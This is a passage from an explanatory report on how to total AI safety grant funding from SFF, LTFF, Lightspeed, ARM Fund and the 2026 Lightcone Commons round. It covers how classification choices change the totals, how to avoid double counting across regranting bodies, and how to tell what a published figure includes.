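
| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| SFF's announced total, with Lightspeed and the excess | $42.3M |
| Apply an AI share of 81% | $34.3M |
| Add LTFF's estimated AI spending | $39.3M |
| Remove the AI part of SFF's grants to LTFF | $38.7M |

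The second step assumes that the first half of 2023 had the same AI share as the second half. The third step multiplies the award-date estimate of LTFF's spending that year, $5.82 million, by an AI share of 87%, which gives $5.06 million.

SFF recommended $564,000 for LTFF and Lightspeed recommended $197,659, which adds up to $761,659. The last step subtracts 81% of this amount, because the rest was no longer in the running total.

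Some of these choices matter far more than others. The next table changes them one at a time.

| Different choice for 2023 | Change from $38.7M |
|---|---|
| Count only clearly AI recipients in SFF's rounds | −$9.1M |
| Use SFF's cumulative list instead of its announcements | −$8.9M |
| Leave out Lightspeed | −$7.6M |
| Leave out the excess | −$2.0M |
| Make the first half's AI share ten points lower or higher | −$2.1M or +$2.1M |
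| Count every SFF recipient except those clearly outside AI | +$1.7M |
| Spread LTFF's spending evenly over each reporting period | +$1.0M |
| Keep SFF's grants to LTFF | +$0.6M |

Double counting between the two funds therefore changes the total by less than 2%. Classification matters about fifteen times as much. A precise total is hard to give because classification depends on judgement, while the overlap is easy to look up.

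Applying the strict AI rule, leaving out Lightspeed and the excess, and using the lower AI share for LTFF gives a total of about $22 million. That is just over half of the highest estimate, $41.8 million. Both figures can be correctly calculated from the same public lists, so the gap comes from choices about what to count.

None of these figures is adjusted for grants that SFF recommended but never paid. Between $10.9 million and $16.6 million of the second 2023 round was still outstanding when SFF announced it. If 15% of that fell through, the same fraction as in LTFF's last payout report, the AI total would be $1.3 million to $2 million lower. But there is no particular reason to think SFF's rate was the same.

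### When the same dollar appears twice

When LTFF regrants money that Tallinn gave it through SFF, SFF's list shows the gift to LTFF and LTFF's list shows the payment to a researcher. Adding the two totals counts the same money twice.

One solution is to drop SFF's grant to LTFF and keep LTFF's grants to researchers. The reverse would mean removing the LTFF grants that Tallinn's money paid for, but LTFF pooled its donations, so there is no meaningful way to identify them. Dropping SFF's grant also counts the money in the year it reaches researchers, which may be later than the year SFF recommended it. LTFF paid out much more in early 2024 than in autumn 2023, so some of the money recommended in 2023 may well have reached researchers in 2024.

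This correction should use the amount LTFF received from SFF, not the amount it requested. In 2021, the managers applied for $1 million to $1.5 million, but LTFF received $675,000, which is the amount the table removes.

Some grants to regranting bodies don't need removing at all. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.142 million for three such organisations in its 2024 main round:

- $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund)
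- $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy
- $90,000 for Manifund

None of them is LTFF, so their grants aren't in either column of the combined table, and removing SFF's support for them would undercount the total. Double counting arises only when someone adds a third list. For example, a total that includes ARM Fund's own grants should leave out the $530,000, or at least the part that ARM Fund passed on.

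That qualification matters because SFF labels all three grants "general support", so an organisation could spend the money on salaries or software instead of regranting it. Money spent that way doesn't appear in a list of regrants and is counted only once, so subtracting the full amount would wrongly remove it from the total.

A recipient can also have two legitimate entries. Lightcone Infrastructure received $25,000 from Marius Hobbhahn's regranting budget at Manifund, and SFF supports it directly too. A list of Lightcone's income should include both amounts. A total across all funders double-counts only any part of SFF's support for Manifund that paid for regrants such as Hobbhahn's.

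Two other arrangements in LTFF's reports look like double counting but usually aren't. In one, funders split the cost of a project. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes sharing the cost of Lucius Caviola's research at Harvard with the EA Meta Fund. The two funds' contributions are separate money, so each should count once.

In the other case, LTFF referred an application to another funder. It referred two grants worth $120,000 to private funders between November 2020 and spring 2021. Zhang and colleagues record another two, worth $501,000, that LTFF referred to other funders for evaluation between January 2022 and April 2023. Neither amount is part of LTFF's payments. If another funder made the grants, they belong in that funder's total.

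The largest known overlap is the $3.5 million in matching funds that Open Philanthropy provided for LTFF in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $2 for every $1 from other donors, so those donors must have given about $1.75 million. The $3.5 million is more than four times what SFF and Lightspeed recommended for LTFF that year, and 65% of what LTFF paid out in the eleven months to March 2024.

The combined table doesn't include Open Philanthropy's grants, so none of this affects it. But adding Open Philanthropy's AI spending to the table without removing its support for LTFF could overstate the total by several million dollars. The match can't be used to estimate that support in other years. A full correction would need a list of the donations LTFF received, but its payout reports list the grants it made instead.

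### Checking a published total

Published totals often give one SFF number per year without saying what it includes. For 2023, the possible numbers are distinctive enough that a reader can sometimes work it out:

| SFF figure for 2023 | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $42.3M | Everything SFF announced |
| $39.8M | The same, without the excess in the second half |
| $32.7M | Everything except Lightspeed |
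| $31.2M | The rows of SFF's cumulative list |
| $30.2M | No Lightspeed and no second-half excess |

However, a figure of "around $31 million" could come from either the cumulative list or an attempt to count only SFF's own process. The two totals are close because the list omits most, but not all, of Lightspeed's grants.

For 2024, the possible figures range from $19.9 million for the main round alone to the $51 million that Tallinn says he gave through all channels. All of these figures include non-AI grants, so each would overestimate AI funding through the channels it covers.

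LTFF's figures can cause a different error because its reporting periods don't match calendar years. The report for January 2022 to April 2023 lists $12.16 million, and counting all of it toward 2022 would overstate that year by about $3 million. The next report's $5.36 million is close to the $5.8 million estimated here for 2023, but only by coincidence, because it includes money from 2024 and leaves out the first four months of 2023.

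A published total can combine several funds. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka says he has helped distribute over $150 million through SFF, LTFF, ARM Fund and Lightspeed. This is plausible as a minimum, because SFF's announced rounds through 2025, which already include Lightspeed's contribution in 2023, add up to $146 million, and LTFF's lifetime total is almost $35 million.

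But it describes his experience, and using it as an AI safety total would be a mistake because it covers many years and several causes. Since it names both SFF and LTFF, it may also double-count money that went from one to the other, though the known transfers add up to only $1.4 million.

### Lightcone Commons

In August 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure opened the first round of its donor platform, Lightcone Commons. Its announcement gave a tentative list of who would pay:

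| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if other funders supplied $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5M together |
| LTFF | about $2M |
| ARM Fund | about $2M |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $0.3M together |

These amounts total at least $24.3 million, near the top of the range that Lightcone Commons expected to distribute. The other funders' amounts were enough to meet Tallinn's condition, even without LTFF and ARM Fund. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the grants are now decided. The final amounts may differ from the planned ones because funders could join or withdraw while the round was open.

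Most of this money should be additional to what SFF lists. Mowshowitz, who agreed to evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons, describes the new platform as complementing SFF. A 2026 total based only on SFF's announcements would therefore leave out up to $10 million from Tallinn, much as the 2024 announcements left out the Initiative Committee.

SFF could still add the Lightcone Commons grants to one of its announcements later. It did this at Tallinn's request with the grants from Lightspeed, which Lightcone Infrastructure also ran. If SFF did the same again, a reader who added its new total to the Lightcone Commons results would count the whole round twice.

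Speculation Grants could create a smaller overlap. Habryka expects that SFF's Speculators will probably be able to use some of their budgets for applicants to Lightcone Commons. When someone makes an early grant on the new platform, the first money the round allocates to that project repays the grantor's budget. Suppose a Speculator gives a project $50,000 and the round then allocates it $200,000. If the same rule applies, the project receives $200,000 in total, but adding the Speculation Grant to the round's allocation would give $250,000.

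The overlap is more likely for LTFF, whose planned $2 million could appear both in the EA Funds database as LTFF spending and in the results of the round. Any correction should subtract only LTFF's portion of each grant, because removing every project it supported could also remove other funders' money.

ARM Fund's contribution needs the same treatment in any total that includes ARM Fund. SFF recommended money for ARM Fund in 2024, and ARM Fund planned to contribute to Lightcone Commons two years later. Some of Tallinn's money could therefore appear in three organisations' records before it reaches a project, although ARM Fund has other donors and may already have spent what SFF recommended.

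People can also apply to the platform through the Epistemics Fund, sponsored by Ought. Applications made this way also enter the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. If that fund publishes its own list, readers will need to check whether the main results already include its grants.

Funders also spend more than projects receive because they pay fees of up to 5% on top of their grants (2% to evaluators and 3% to the platform). Large donors pay lower rates. A round that delivers $20 million to projects could therefore cost its funders $21 million.

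In other respects, Lightcone Commons should be easier to count than SFF. It gives Matching Pledges no special treatment, so fewer of its grants should depend on later fundraising. Funders also commit to paying within two months of approving their final amounts, and the platform bars those who don't from future rounds. One round is planned to finish in late October, so most of its money should reach projects by the end of 2026. The next is due to finish in January 2027, so its grants would count toward 2027 even though some projects will have applied in 2026.
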